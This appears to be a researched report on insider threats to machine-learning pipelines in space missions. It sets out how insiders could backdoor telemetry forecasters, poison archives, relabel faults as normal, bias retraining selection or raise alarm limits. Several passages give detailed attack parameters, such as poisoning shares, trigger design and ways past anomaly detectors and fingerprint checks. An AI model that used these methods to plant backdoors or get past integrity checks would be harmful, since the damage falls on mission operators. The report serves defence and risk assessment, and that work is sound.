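# Insider threats to machine-learning pipelines in space systems

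## What machine learning does a satellite mission use, and who can change it?

Satellite operators use machine learning to monitor spacecraft health, plan missions, manage radio links and process images. The behaviour of machine-learning software comes from example data instead of hand-written rules. Insider threats come from operators, engineers, contractors and suppliers' employees who misuse their legitimate access to this software. The harm insiders can do depends on how a mission is laid out, which models it relies on and who works on those models.

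### Ground segment, spacecraft and links

The ground segment consists of the ground stations, control centres, networks and data stores on Earth that run a mission. Ground stations hold the antennas and radio equipment. Mission control plans the spacecraft's activities, sends it commands and monitors its telemetry, the measurements it sends down about its own state, such as temperatures, voltages and currents. Other facilities process, calibrate and archive the data. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ground segment among the most exposed parts of a satellite system, because it often shares connections with office networks and outside service providers. Some operators also rent antenna time from cloud companies such as Amazon, so their link to the satellite depends on a second organisation's staff and accounts.

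A spacecraft has two main parts, the bus and the payload. The bus supplies power, controls temperature and pointing, and runs the radio and the central computer. The payload is the equipment that does the mission's work, such as a camera, a radar or a communications relay. The uplink is the radio link that carries commands and software updates to the spacecraft, and the downlink brings telemetry and payload data back. Technicians can almost never reach a satellite after launch, so a new or retrained model from Earth has to pass through the ground segment and the uplink before it can run on board.

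### Which models run where

Most telemetry monitoring still starts from the limit check, an alarm that sounds when a value leaves a fixed range. Limit checks miss odd behaviour inside the range, and there is a lot of telemetry to check. Each of the two GRACE Follow-On satellites produces about 80,000 housekeeping parameters, according to *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (2025), by Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). DLR's learned monitor, ATHMoS, has been in operation since 2022 on the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, where it analyses more than 1,000 parameters. The French space agency CNES has also built a monitor, which *Improving AI monitoring of early life satellites using transfer learning* describes as a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the outline of normal data and flags whatever falls outside it.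 CNES uses AI alongside the older checks.

The European Space Agency (ESA) has moved from detection to forecasting. Its operations centre in Darmstadt, ESOC, uses a telemetry forecaster, 4caster, operationally on one mission and a language-model assistant for tracing the causes of anomalies on two. Six missions use OCAI, a tool that searches and correlates data across systems. ESA reported these counts before its 2025 programme had finished, so they probably understate present use. Another forecasting model, N-HiTS, is a candidate for operational use at ESOC, and most of the relevant published research on backdoors in spacecraft telemetry models concerns it.

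None of these systems controls a spacecraft. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues), a paper for the SpaceSec workshop of February 2026, describes learned telemetry analysis as an advisory tool for operators. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) explains that onboard fault detection still relies on fixed thresholds, waiting times to confirm a fault, and supervision from the ground. The paper's own neural detector monitors 16 telemetry channels from four reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. It scored between 0.97 and 1 at separating normal from faulty data, where 1 is perfect, but the faults were artificial ones added to real telemetry. DLR planned a first trial of an onboard version of ATHMoS on a small satellite due for launch in early 2026.

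Image processing is the most advanced use of machine learning in orbit. ESA's Phi-Sat-1, launched in 2020, ran a neural network that recognised cloud, so that the satellite could send down only useful pictures. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen missions, launched between 1998 and 2025, that flew machine learning or earlier forms of AI. Of the recent ones, CogniSAT-6 detects ships and uses the result to decide where to look next, and Planet Labs' Pelican-2 carries a graphics processor to analyse images as they arrive.

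A few spacecraft have trained models themselves. ESA's OPS-SAT retrained one on live flight data, and a D-Orbit satellite trained a cloud detector. In August 2025, Lupu and colleagues trained an image model on a graphics processor aboard a small satellite, then used it to keep the spacecraft pointed at the Moon. The labels for that training came from Earth, so the people who prepared them helped decide what the model learned, even though it was trained in orbit.

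Mission planning mostly happens on the ground, and planning tools labelled "AI" may not use machine learning. Weber and Franke's *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* describes a planning tool for ESA's Mars Express that uses constraint programming and network-flow methods. An insider could alter its rules and data, but it has no training set to poison. Researchers have also developed learned planners by applying reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, to collision avoidance and observation scheduling.

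Machine learning is less established in radio links. Models that change frequency to escape jamming remain experimental, and Shigol and colleagues found no in-orbit deployment of learned beam hopping, which moves a satellite's beams between regions as demand shifts. The models that operators consult every day are mostly in the ground segment, where the most people can access them.

### One telemetry model, from archive to retraining

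A machine-learning pipeline is the sequence of data collection, labelling, training, testing, packaging, use and retraining. ATHMoS is a good example because it is in daily use and Helmsauer and colleagues describe its steps. They do not publish its access rights, so we have to infer who can change each part from who must work on it. The division of jobs will differ between control centres.

The pipeline starts at the archive, where ATHMoS reads stored telemetry, usually in a daily batch. Its software removes stretches with missing data, interpolates the rest to even time steps and sorts parameters into types, because an on/off flag needs different treatment from a temperature. A data engineer maintains these steps and can change the model's input without changing the model. The system administrator who runs the servers can do the same, and may have no other role in the project. *Trojan horse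 hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) includes manipulation on servers among the ways to poison spacecraft data, along with false signals and interception in transit.

Labelling comes next for many models. ATHMoS skips this step by using a clustering method to group similar data and discard obvious outliers, on the assumption that what remains is mostly normal. When a model or its test does need labelled anomalies, people who know the spacecraft do the labelling. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that ESA's public telemetry benchmark took more than a year of close cooperation between spacecraft operations engineers and machine-learning engineers. A data engineer would find it hard to overrule a flight-control engineer who says that a strange voltage curve was routine,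 so flight-control engineers have considerable influence over models they may never open.

ATHMoS typically needs a year of training data for each parameter to capture seasonal changes. It divides the year into 90-minute windows, each about the length of one low orbit, and starts a new window every 30 minutes. This yields roughly 17,500 sets of summary values per parameter, from which the model learns normal behaviour. The model developer chooses the features and settings and writes the code. Access at this stage can extend beyond the agency's own staff. For example, AInabler, the ESOC platform on which users build, train and deploy models, is open to ESA affiliates, contractors and third-party collaborators as well as internal projects.

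Before a change goes live at DLR, an automated system runs the new configuration on telemetry from several satellites and compares the results with those of the operational version. Developers have to be able to edit such tests, and in a small team the person who changes the model may well also maintain its test. European space software must also pass verification and qualification under the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). An auditor may still lack a model's training data. According to Kotowski and colleagues, this can happen when the auditor has limited permissions, when training is spread over several sites that do not pool their data, or when a subcontractor or the spacecraft itself has trained the model.

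Packaging turns a tested model into something a mission can install. For a ground tool, the developer hands over code, settings and the stored model, and a system administrator puts them on the operations servers. A model bound for orbit goes through more steps. Someone builds a software image, gives it version numbers and a manifest, and stages it on a ground server. Flight controllers then send it up during a pass. Everyone involved in getting the model to orbit can have access to the file for a while.

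ATHMoS scores each new window by how far it lies from the behaviour on record. It raises a high-priority alert only if the deviation persists across neighbouring windows, which overlap. Flight controllers and subsystem engineers read the alerts and decide what to do. They can also report false alarms and missed anomalies on an internal wiki and in review meetings, and DLR lets them reclassify alerts caused by planned events such as manoeuvres.

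The cycle then repeats with retraining, which means updating a model on newer data. Fine-tuning is retraining that starts from the existing model. ATHMoS keeps a long-term model, which covers a year of data and replaces its oldest week with the newest every week, and a short-term model, which covers a month and moves forward every day. Retraining leaves out data that earlier runs marked as high-priority anomalies, so one week's alerts help to select the next week's training data. Anyone who can change an alert's status, or the rule that sets it, may therefore be able to change the model as well. Daily retraining gives an insider a new opportunity every day, rather than the single opportunity offered by a model that is trained once and frozen.

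Subcontractors may work on one stage of the pipeline or several. One company may only clean data, while another delivers a finished model and its test report. In the second case, the operator's own staff may have legitimate access to everything except the most important part of the pipeline.

### The insider among six kinds of attacker

Shigol and colleagues sort the possible attackers on satellite machine learning into six tiers, in this order: individuals and activists, commercial competitors, terrorist groups, insiders, organised crime and state-sponsored actors. They define insiders as people who have legitimate access through their work for the operator, a contractor or a supplier, and who abuse that trust for their own gain, out of ideology or under coercion. According to the paper, these insiders embed backdoors, leak data and tamper with retraining. Peled and colleagues use the same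 six tiers in their wider study of satellite attacks and add the manufacturing line to the places where an insider may have access.

Five of the scheme's tiers describe who the attackers are or what they want, while the fourth describes what access they have. An engineer who takes money from a foreign intelligence service therefore fits both the fourth tier and the sixth. Weber and Franke, who work at the space-services company Telespazio, include this overlap in their definition of "compromised insiders", who seek financial gain by cooperating with outside attackers. It is safer to read the fourth tier as a kind of access that attackers in any of the other five might try to gain by recruiting someone.

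Cases that look alike in a log file can still differ in motive. A malicious insider chooses to do harm, for money, out of a grievance or for a cause. A coerced insider acts under threat or blackmail and may want to be caught. Careless employees intend no harm, but under pressure they load the wrong file or mislabel a week of data. Weber and Franke classify them under human error, separately from insiders. The definition at the start of this section also excludes them, because they misuse nothing on purpose. Their mistakes can damage a model just as badly, though, and some security programmes cover both groups.

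An outsider with stolen credentials appears in the log under a trusted name but may know little about the mission. Better login checks can stop the outsider, but not an insider who has a genuine login and also knows which alerts the night shift tends to ignore.

### Poisoning, backdoors, triggers and data leakage

Poisoning means changing training data or labels so that the model trained on them misbehaves. If someone slips altered battery readings into the archive before the weekly retraining, a telemetry monitor could learn to treat a slow battery fault as normal. Kotowski and colleagues point out that gradual drift in the data, a new sequence of commands or an unusual manoeuvre may look like poisoning to an investigator.

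A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by editing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In a telemetry forecaster, the trigger might be a short wave added to one or more channels, which makes the model predict that the same wave will come again. Without the trigger, the model behaves almost exactly like a clean one, so ordinary performance figures reveal little about whether a model has a backdoor.

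Tampering with retraining overlaps with both but is broader than either. It includes changes to the schedule, the settings, or the filters that select the next model's training data.

Data leakage here means the escape of confidential data or model weights. Machine-learning engineers also use the term for the mistake of letting test data into the training set, which makes a model look better than it is. PINEBERRY's *Detect Leaking Data*, the announcement of a hackathon from an ESA-funded project on secure and explainable AI, uses the term in the security sense, for the escape of sensitive or proprietary information through malicious agents.

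### Two public lists of attacks and risks

Defenders who want a checklist have two main public starting points. The first is SPARTA, a catalogue of attack techniques against spacecraft and their countermeasures, maintained by The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation. Its entries are numbered and linked, so a reader can go from a technique to a countermeasure and then to a formal requirement. For example, the entry *Insider Threat Protection* calls for a programme against both malicious and negligent acts by people with legitimate access, including insiders who pose as a colleague. It links to attacks on the ground system, on partner sites and on assembly and testing before launch. Another linked technique covers the update route to a spacecraft in orbit, from source repositories and build steps to staging servers and transmission. Stolen credentials appear under a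 separate technique, masquerading.

SPARTA covers spacecraft and ground systems much more thoroughly than models. When Weber and Franke checked it for their March 2024 paper, they found explicit entries for poisoned AI training data and sensor spoofing, but no other AI-specific techniques. The catalogue may have grown since. An intrusion into the update route still fits easily into its categories, whether the file sent to orbit contains a model or other software.

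ESA's Catalogue of Security Risks for AI Applications in Space focuses on the model. It came out of PINEBERRY, a project by the Polish company KP Labs, ESA and the Warsaw University of Technology, and KP Labs' *PINEBERRY* (2025) presents it as guidance for developers and operators. Only registered users from ESA's member states can read the full text. PINEBERRY's public *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025) covers nine common risks, including data poisoning and trojan horse attacks (also called backdoors). It suggests possible mitigations and maps the risks to guidance from the US standards institute NIST, the software-security foundation OWASP and the data company Snowflake. A subcontractor outside the member states who trains a model for a European mission may therefore have only this summary to work from.

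## How can an insider hide a backdoor in a satellite model?

ESA, KP Labs and the Warsaw University of Technology deliberately poisoned a set of telemetry models for Trojan Horse Hunt, an open competition that ran from May to August 2025. These models are the most detailed public example of hidden backdoors in satellite software. Contestants received them and had to work out what each trigger looked like. The organisers, Kotowski and colleagues, chose this attack because they and engineers at ESOC had identified poisoning telemetry models as one of the main threats to AI in space operations.

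### From a clean forecaster to a poisoned one

The organisers began with a clean N-HiTS model, a forecasting design that ESOC is considering for operational use. N-HiTS is a neural network in which some groups of layers follow slow trends in a signal and others follow fast ones. The competition's version has about 12.7 million weights. Its training data covered 14 years of telemetry from three channels of one ESA mission, all with a clear periodic pattern. The organisers averaged the original readings, which arrived about every 30 seconds, into 736,417 ten-minute steps. The model uses any 400 consecutive steps, a little under three days, to forecast the next 400.

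Kotowski and colleagues described the poisoning in March 2026, after the competition had closed. They split the last tenth of the archive into three equal parts. They left the first part clean to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and added the same trigger to the second every 400 steps. They fine-tuned the clean model on these two parts together, then used the third part, also poisoned, to check whether the backdoor worked. They repeated this with a different trigger each time, producing 45 models.

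The poisoned part used for fine-tuning is 1/30 of the archive, or about five and a half months of telemetry. Most of its readings are genuine, because each trigger lasts only 75 steps, about 12 hours. By this arithmetic, 50 to 60 copies of a trigger were enough to plant a backdoor, and they changed little more than half a percent of the archive. However, half of the data in the fine-tuning run came from the poisoned part. An insider who chooses the data for a fine-tuning run therefore has a much easier job than one who can only slip a few readings into a long archive.

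The triggers included sine waves, square waves and a random-looking oscillation, in one, two or all three channels. One of the 45 models had no trigger and served as a check for false alarms. To keep each poisoned model close to the clean one, the organisers tried to stop fine-tuning as soon as the poisoned model reacted properly to its trigger. Because they discarded triggers that the model failed to learn or copied too weakly, the 44 working backdoors are good evidence that the method can succeed, but they do not give a success rate.

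### Two conditions for a hidden backdoor

Let X be a stretch of clean telemetry and T the trigger. Let C be the clean model and P the poisoned one. The backdoor meets two conditions:

- Without the trigger: P(X) ≈ C(X)
- With the trigger: P(X + T) ≈ C(X) + T

"X + T" means that the attacker adds the trigger's values, point by point, to existing readings. The poisoned model then adds a copy of the trigger to its usual forecast. For example, if a temperature normally follows a smooth curve and the trigger is a half-degree ripple, the poisoned model forecasts the same curve with another half-degree ripple in it. The organisers confirmed that the clean model did not react significantly to any of the triggers.

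Fine-tuning has this effect because the triggers are regularly spaced. When a training window has a trigger in its input, the next trigger usually falls in the stretch that the model must predict. Predicting the second trigger whenever the first is present reduces the model's error, so the model learns to do it. It learns ordinary cycles in the telemetry the same way, and nobody has to change the training code.

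An ordinary accuracy test covers only the first condition. A tester gives the model some telemetry, compares its forecasts with what the spacecraft did, and averages the errors. If the telemetry contains no trigger, the clean and poisoned models make almost the same forecasts and get almost the same score. The tester is unlikely to include the trigger by chance, since it is a particular sequence of 75 values in up to three channels. Some of the poisoned models also react to slightly shifted versions of their trigger, but even then one triggered window among 10,000 would barely change the average error. Test data from a poisoned archive can make the poisoned model score better than the clean one, because the second copy of the trigger counts as the correct answer.

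### What a false forecast could do to a mission

The worst case that Kotowski and colleagues describe is a spacecraft that repeatedly enters safe mode, a protective state in which it stops its normal work and waits for help from the ground. They suggest that an attacker who knows the telemetry pattern of a particular manoeuvre or event could poison the model to predict that it will soon happen again. If the event were a fault, and controllers or an automatic rule responded to the forecast by putting the spacecraft into safe mode, the recovery might produce the same pattern and restart the cycle. They also describe a milder case, in which many false forecasts confuse mission controllers.

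The milder case is more plausible for now. The competition tested forecasts, not the decisions people make with them. Learned telemetry tools still only advise operators, so a person or another program has to act on a forecast before the spacecraft does anything. False forecasts could still waste controllers' time during a busy pass, or lead them to ignore the tool when it is right.

Using a real event as the trigger would also make the attack easier to carry out. To activate a planted backdoor with an artificial ripple, the attacker must get the ripple into live telemetry, for example through a server they can write to. A manoeuvre produces its pattern in the telemetry without this step. A flight-control engineer who helps plan manoeuvres could know the activation date in advance and never touch the live data.

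In the competition's backdoor, the false part of the forecast is a copy of the trigger. A large false change in the forecast therefore needs an equally large disturbance in the input, which a simple limit check might catch. Backdoors from research outside the space sector do not have this constraint.

### Backdoors that forecast whatever the attacker chooses

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor attack on forecasts of several related signals. The attacker chooses a target pattern, separate from the trigger, that the model should forecast when the trigger appears in its input. The attacker changes only the training data, inserting the trigger and overwriting the readings just after it with the target. A small neural network, trained using a stand-in forecaster, designs the trigger within a size limit. In the main experiments, the attacker altered 3% of time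 points and 30% of channels, and the models forecast 12 steps from the previous 12.

The table gives errors averaged over three forecasting models, in each dataset's own units. A smaller distance from the target means a more successful attack. The clean models' distances come from inputs without a trigger.

| Dataset | Ordinary error, clean model | Ordinary error, poisoned model | Distance from target, clean model | Distance from target, poisoned model |
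|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (electricity) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

On the traffic data, the poisoned models' forecasts matched the attacker's target about as accurately as they matched normal traffic. Their error on normal data rose slightly on two datasets and fell on the other three, so it would not have revealed the poisoning. Lin and colleagues also found that time points were easiest to poison where a clean model already forecast badly. For a spacecraft, these would presumably occur during manoeuvres and other unusual periods, when odd readings surprise engineers least.

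*Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) presents a version in which the target can appear at a chosen place in the forecast instead of straight after the trigger. The attacker needs full access to the training data but does not have to know the forecasting model's design or settings. Few outsiders could get that access, but a data engineer has it as part of the job. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) expresses all these attacks in one formula, in which the answer in a poisoned training window is the true continuation plus a deviation that is present only when the window ends with a trigger. In the competition, the deviation is T itself. An attacker free to choose the target could also use a deviation that turns the forecast of a developing fault into a flat, healthy-looking line.

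These attacks reached only 12 steps ahead. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 720, more than the competition's 400. It also spreads the trigger over several related channels, usually including the target channel, the one whose forecast it changes. The method estimates which channels influence the target most and after what delay, then uses those delays to time a short piece of the trigger in each. On a satellite, an engineer investigating a strange battery forecast might find only a short, mild ripple in the battery readings, because the rest of the trigger was in a solar-array current some hours earlier.

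Across 42 combinations of dataset and model, BadTime's average distance from the target was 0.29, compared with 0.67 for BackTime, and ordinary error rose by only 0.7%. Xiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training samples by default, but the attack still worked with 1%. However, they assume that the attacker controls the training process as well as the data, which is more power than BackTime's attacker has.

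Both teams checked whether two standard anomaly detectors could find the altered data. Lin and colleagues reported results close to guessing. In Xiang and colleagues' test, the detectors did better against BackTime, scoring between about 0.6 and 0.8 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on three electricity datasets. Scores against BadTime mostly stayed near 0.5, because its triggers start from real pieces of the data and remain within the data's usual range. The detectors were much better at finding a crude shift of three standard deviations. Screening the data may therefore catch a clumsy insider, but probably not one who has studied what normal readings look like.

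### SPARTA's entry on poisoned training data

An insider can also target models other than forecasters. SPARTA's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), which The Aerospace Corporation last revised in March 2026, lists the poisoning of AI training data as technique EX-0012.13. The technique applies to onboard image recognition, data compression, anomaly screening and guidance aids, and to planning tools on the ground. The entry rates its notional risk at 14, 9 and 9 for missions of high, medium and low criticality. These scores help engineers rank threats and are not measured frequencies.

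*Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) criticized an earlier version for treating poisoning only as a way to weaken attack detection and for not separating training on the ground from training in orbit. The current version covers many more uses of machine learning but still does not make that separation.

One variant is the clean-label backdoor, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. In an ordinary poisoned image set, a picture of a harbour might be labelled "airport", and a reviewer could notice the mistake. A clean-label attacker adds a faint pattern to pictures of harbours and leaves the labels alone. The model learns to connect the pattern with harbours, and later reports a harbour wherever the pattern appears. *Narcissus* (2022) needed to alter only 0.05% of the training set. Designing such triggers once took a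 lot of computing, but *Checkerboard* (2026) gives a formula that produces an effective one without any training data or practice model. Both papers describe general attacks and are not satellite studies.

Checking labels is even less useful for a forecasting model. Its labels are the telemetry values that came next, so someone who rewrites the archive changes the inputs and the labels together.

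SPARTA also lists corrupted calibration and ground-truth products. Calibration products convert raw sensor counts into physical values such as brightness. Ground truth is reference data, such as a surveyed land-cover map, that the pipeline accepts as correct. An error in either can spread to every training example built from it. A review of model permissions could easily miss the person who maintains a calibration file, because that person may have no access to the model.

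The poisoned model then goes to orbit as a routine update. Ordinary checks on the upload may pass, because an authorised developer built the file and an authorised controller sent it. One countermeasure linked to the entry is a list of programs approved to run on the spacecraft. According to SPARTA, such a list does not stop the misuse of an approved program, and a backdoored model runs inside one. Once the model is in use, a pattern in an image, in telemetry or in a radio signal can activate the backdoor, possibly after the insider has left the company.

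### Backdoors in satellite images

Most of the well-known work on image backdoors dates from 2022 or earlier. The first tests on satellite pictures used a white square of 25 by 25 pixels, which an analyst could easily spot. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) covers these early attacks and the move towards hidden triggers.

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, made the trigger practically invisible. They separated each image into a coarse pattern of light and dark and its fine detail, then blended the coarse part of a trigger picture into the image and kept the image's fine detail. In their experiments, they poisoned 30% of the training images and changed the labels to match.

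On land-use photographs without the trigger, the accuracy of ResNet18, a common image network, fell from 95.7% to 93.8%. With the trigger, it misclassified 88.8% of images. Dräger and colleagues also tested networks that label every pixel, using QuickBird satellite images of Zurich. One of these, U-Net, dropped from a score of 77.1 to 75.2 on images without the trigger and mislabelled 87.4% of pixels in images with it.

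These figures probably overstate what an insider could do unnoticed. A 30% share is large, and a reviewer who compared pictures with labels would soon find mistakes. The success rate also includes every wrong answer, and causing any error is easier than forcing a particular one. The pictures were finished colour images, many taken from aircraft, whereas an onboard model may work with much rawer data.

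### Changing the data or changing the weights

An insider who poisons data needs permission to write to the archive, the labels or the software that prepares them. The insider does not need access to the model, because colleagues will train the backdoor into it during a normal run. The altered readings stay in the archive as evidence. They differ from older backups and from any untouched recording of the original downlink, and server logs may show who wrote them. Every retraining on the same archive can also plant the backdoor again. A mission that trains only on recent data, as DLR does with ATHMoS, eventually drops the poisoned period.

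Editing the weights requires write access to the stored model, either on a developer's computer or on the server from which it is deployed. Inspecting the training data does not reveal the edit, because the data is unchanged. However, any edit changes the model file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. An auditor can compare that code with the provenance record, a protected record of which data, code and people produced the model. This check works only if someone else recorded the fingerprint before the edit, because a developer who alters the model before registering it leaves no mismatch.

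Direct edits to a model's parameters can be effective. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that one type of network lost less than 1.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on general image benchmarks. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, the trigger worked on 70.8% of images for that network and 75.0% for another. The tests did not involve telemetry.

An insider who controls the training run gets some of both. The competition's organisers had this control, since they picked the fine-tuning data and adjusted every weight. The attacker in Xiang and colleagues can also change the training code so that rare poisoned examples count for more. Such changes may show up in code history, settings and logs, but an outside company that trains the model may give the operator only the finished file. Defences have started with the simpler threat. *TimeGuard* (2026) uses BackTime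 as its standard attack and leaves BadTime-style attacks for later work.

Later training on clean data weakens a backdoor, though slowly. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on clean data from three datasets. Using 5% of the original training data removed between 18% and 52% of the backdoor's effect, and using half removed at least 86%. Ordinary accuracy stayed close to that of a clean model, so measuring it would not reveal whether the backdoor was gone. Regular retraining should therefore weaken a backdoor made by a single edit to the weights, but it offers little protection while poisoned readings remain in the archive.

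Thummala and colleagues expect insiders to be the attackers most likely to know a model completely. They also argue that anyone able to command the spacecraft directly would rather wreck or delete a model than attempt a subtle attack. That seems right for an attacker in a hurry, but an insider who wants to keep a job or be paid again has good reason to prefer a backdoor that does nothing for a year.

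### How far the laboratory results carry over

The studies closest to spacecraft monitoring come from other industries. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) covers models that classify faults in computer-controlled equipment. With 10% to 40% of the data poisoned, the models scored well on clean inputs but failed when the trigger was present. *Mind the Intention* (2026) covers backdoors in models whose forecasts are used to run electricity networks. It deals with operations as well as forecasting errors, whereas the ESA competition dealt only with forecasts.

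Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated only one kind of attack, in which the triggers had a fixed length and fairly simple shapes, and the response copied the trigger. They used three channels, while a real satellite may have thousands, and added the triggers after averaging the data. If someone altered the raw archive instead, the averaging would blur a pulse of a few seconds but hardly affect a 12-hour ripple. A pipeline like ATHMoS also leaves high-priority anomalies out of its retraining data, so the trigger would have to be mild enough not to raise an alert.

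The competition's results apply most directly to neural forecasters such as N-HiTS, and less directly to the monitors that controllers already use every day. Those monitors, including ATHMoS and the CNES monitor, check whether new data resembles past data. They do not produce forecasts, so the two conditions above do not describe them.

The experiments also give the attacker plenty of time, the training data and often a copy of the model. These conditions fit an insider better than an outsider, who would first have to steal the data and the model. The competition's organisers could test each backdoor and discard the failures. A developer with a copy of the archive and the clean model could do the same on a private computer, where the operator keeps no logs.

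## How can retraining be tampered with without a backdoor?

An insider can make a telemetry monitor miss faults without a trigger, by mislabelling data, raising an alarm limit or cancelling a retraining run. People who handle labels, limits and retraining every day already have the access to do this. The damage is less precise than a backdoor's, but easier to explain away as a mistake or as a change in the spacecraft.

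### Why models need retraining

A satellite's normal behaviour changes during its life. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) traces such changes to ageing components, different operating modes and new mission phases. As a result, the data a model receives stops resembling the data it learned from, which engineers call concept drift. A monitor trained on a new battery may raise alarms five years later, even if the battery is ageing as expected.

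*Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of retraining over a whole mission. The spacecraft selects unfamiliar inputs and sends them to the ground, experts label them, and the labels go back up for retraining. Operators do this in batches because storage, radio time and expert labour are limited. They give each update a version number and test it before use.

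In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) refit a monitor every month using only the previous month's unlabeled data. They tested it on one ESA mission over 161 monthly windows, and each retraining took about 17 minutes on an ordinary processor. An insider on such a mission would have well over a hundred chances to interfere. Shigol and colleagues also treat continuous retraining as an opportunity for poisoning, which ranked among the top five attacks in all five satellite applications they assessed.

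The amount of old data that a mission retrains on affects how strongly tampering changes the model and how long the effect lasts. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes a sliding window, which uses only the newest data, from full-history retraining, which uses all the data collected so far. A week of altered readings makes up almost a quarter of a one-month window but only 0.2% of a ten-year archive, so it affects a model trained on the short window much more strongly, though for less time.

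### Faults marked as normal

Anyone who labels faults can train a model to accept them by labelling them as normal. They need an account on the labelling tool or, in a system like ATHMoS, permission to change the status of alerts that keep data out of retraining.

The correct label may depend on information that is not in the telemetry. In ESA's benchmark, a reset commanded by controllers counts as a "rare nominal event", while an uncommanded reset counts as an anomaly. One of the two missions has 613 rare nominal events and only 31 anomalies. An engineer could move a spontaneous reset into the larger group by changing one entry, and a reviewer looking at the curve might see nothing wrong. Kotowski and colleagues describe some mislabelling in their dataset as inevitable even after several rounds of checking, so an insider caught with a false label could claim it was a mistake.

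Here is an invented example of what false labels do to an alarm. A sensor reads 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm sounds at the mean plus three standard deviations:

20 + 3 × 1 = 23

An insider now marks some fault readings as normal. They lie around 26, also with a standard deviation of 1, and make up 5% of the data for the next retraining. The new mean is

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 26 = 20.3

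The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, gains a term for the distance of 6 between the two groups:

1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 6² = 2.71

The standard deviation is therefore about 1.65, and the alarm threshold moves to 20.3 + 3 × 1.65, or about 25.2. A fault at 25 would have set off the old alarm but would not set off the new one. The new alarm would also miss more than a fifth of faults like those the insider relabelled.

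A formula based on the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) limits the damage. The median is the middle value of the data, and the MAD is the median distance from it. Multiplying the MAD by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. With 5% faults mixed in, the median is 20.07 and the scaled MAD is 1.06, so the alarm threshold stays near 23.3. The table extends the example to larger shares of faults.

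| Share of fault readings marked as normal | Alarm from mean and standard deviation | Alarm from median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 23.3 |
| 10% | 26.8 | 23.6 |
| 20% | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| 30% | 30.6 | 26.1 |

The median-based alarm still catches a fault at 25 when 20% of the data is false, but not when 30% is. If the training window is short, an insider could reach 30% in nine or ten days. Alcarria and colleagues use the MAD similarly, to filter outliers from each month's data before training.

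### Choosing what the model sees

An insider who controls the rule that selects the training data can also bias a model using only genuine, correctly labelled data.

Banerjee and colleagues tested several such rules on a model that estimates a satellite's orientation from pictures. They trained it on 300 simulated images of the satellite against black space, then gave it 100 batches of 20 images. Some images had the Earth in the background or a lens flare, and the number of faulty pixels increased over time. After each batch, they retrained the model on the images the rule had selected. The best rule performed about as well as labelling every image, with half the labels. It chose varied images, because a rule that picks only the images the model is least certain about may select many of the same kind and improve the model only for that kind.

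An insider could create the same problem on purpose, for example with a selection rule that skips every picture with the Earth in the background. The retrained model would then perform poorly on those pictures. An auditor could check for this by comparing the selected images with the rejected ones, but if the selection takes place on board, the spacecraft may have deleted the images it did not send down.

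Someone who marked ordinary readings in ATHMoS as high-priority anomalies could keep them out of the next model's training data. That model would then treat a narrower range of readings as normal and raise more false alarms.

### Thresholds, settings and test sets

Raising the alarm limit directly is simpler than altering the data used to set it. It requires write access to a configuration file or, for a model in orbit, to the uplink. Thummala and colleagues note that a spacecraft may keep such limits in a small permanent memory, separate from the model, and that changing them could disable particular functions.

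Alcarria and colleagues recalculate their limit every month from the most extreme anomaly scores. To prevent jumps, they weight the old limit at 95% and the new calculation at 5%, and never let the limit move by more than 5% in a month. An insider who could only poison the data would therefore have to supply extreme data every month for a year to raise the limit by 80%.

An administrator who edited the stored limit would bypass this protection. The smoothing would then help the insider, because each month of clean data would remove only 5% of the excess. If the value calculated from clean data stayed the same, about half of the excess would remain after 13 months. Someone would have to notice the altered limit and reset it, because correcting the data would not be enough.

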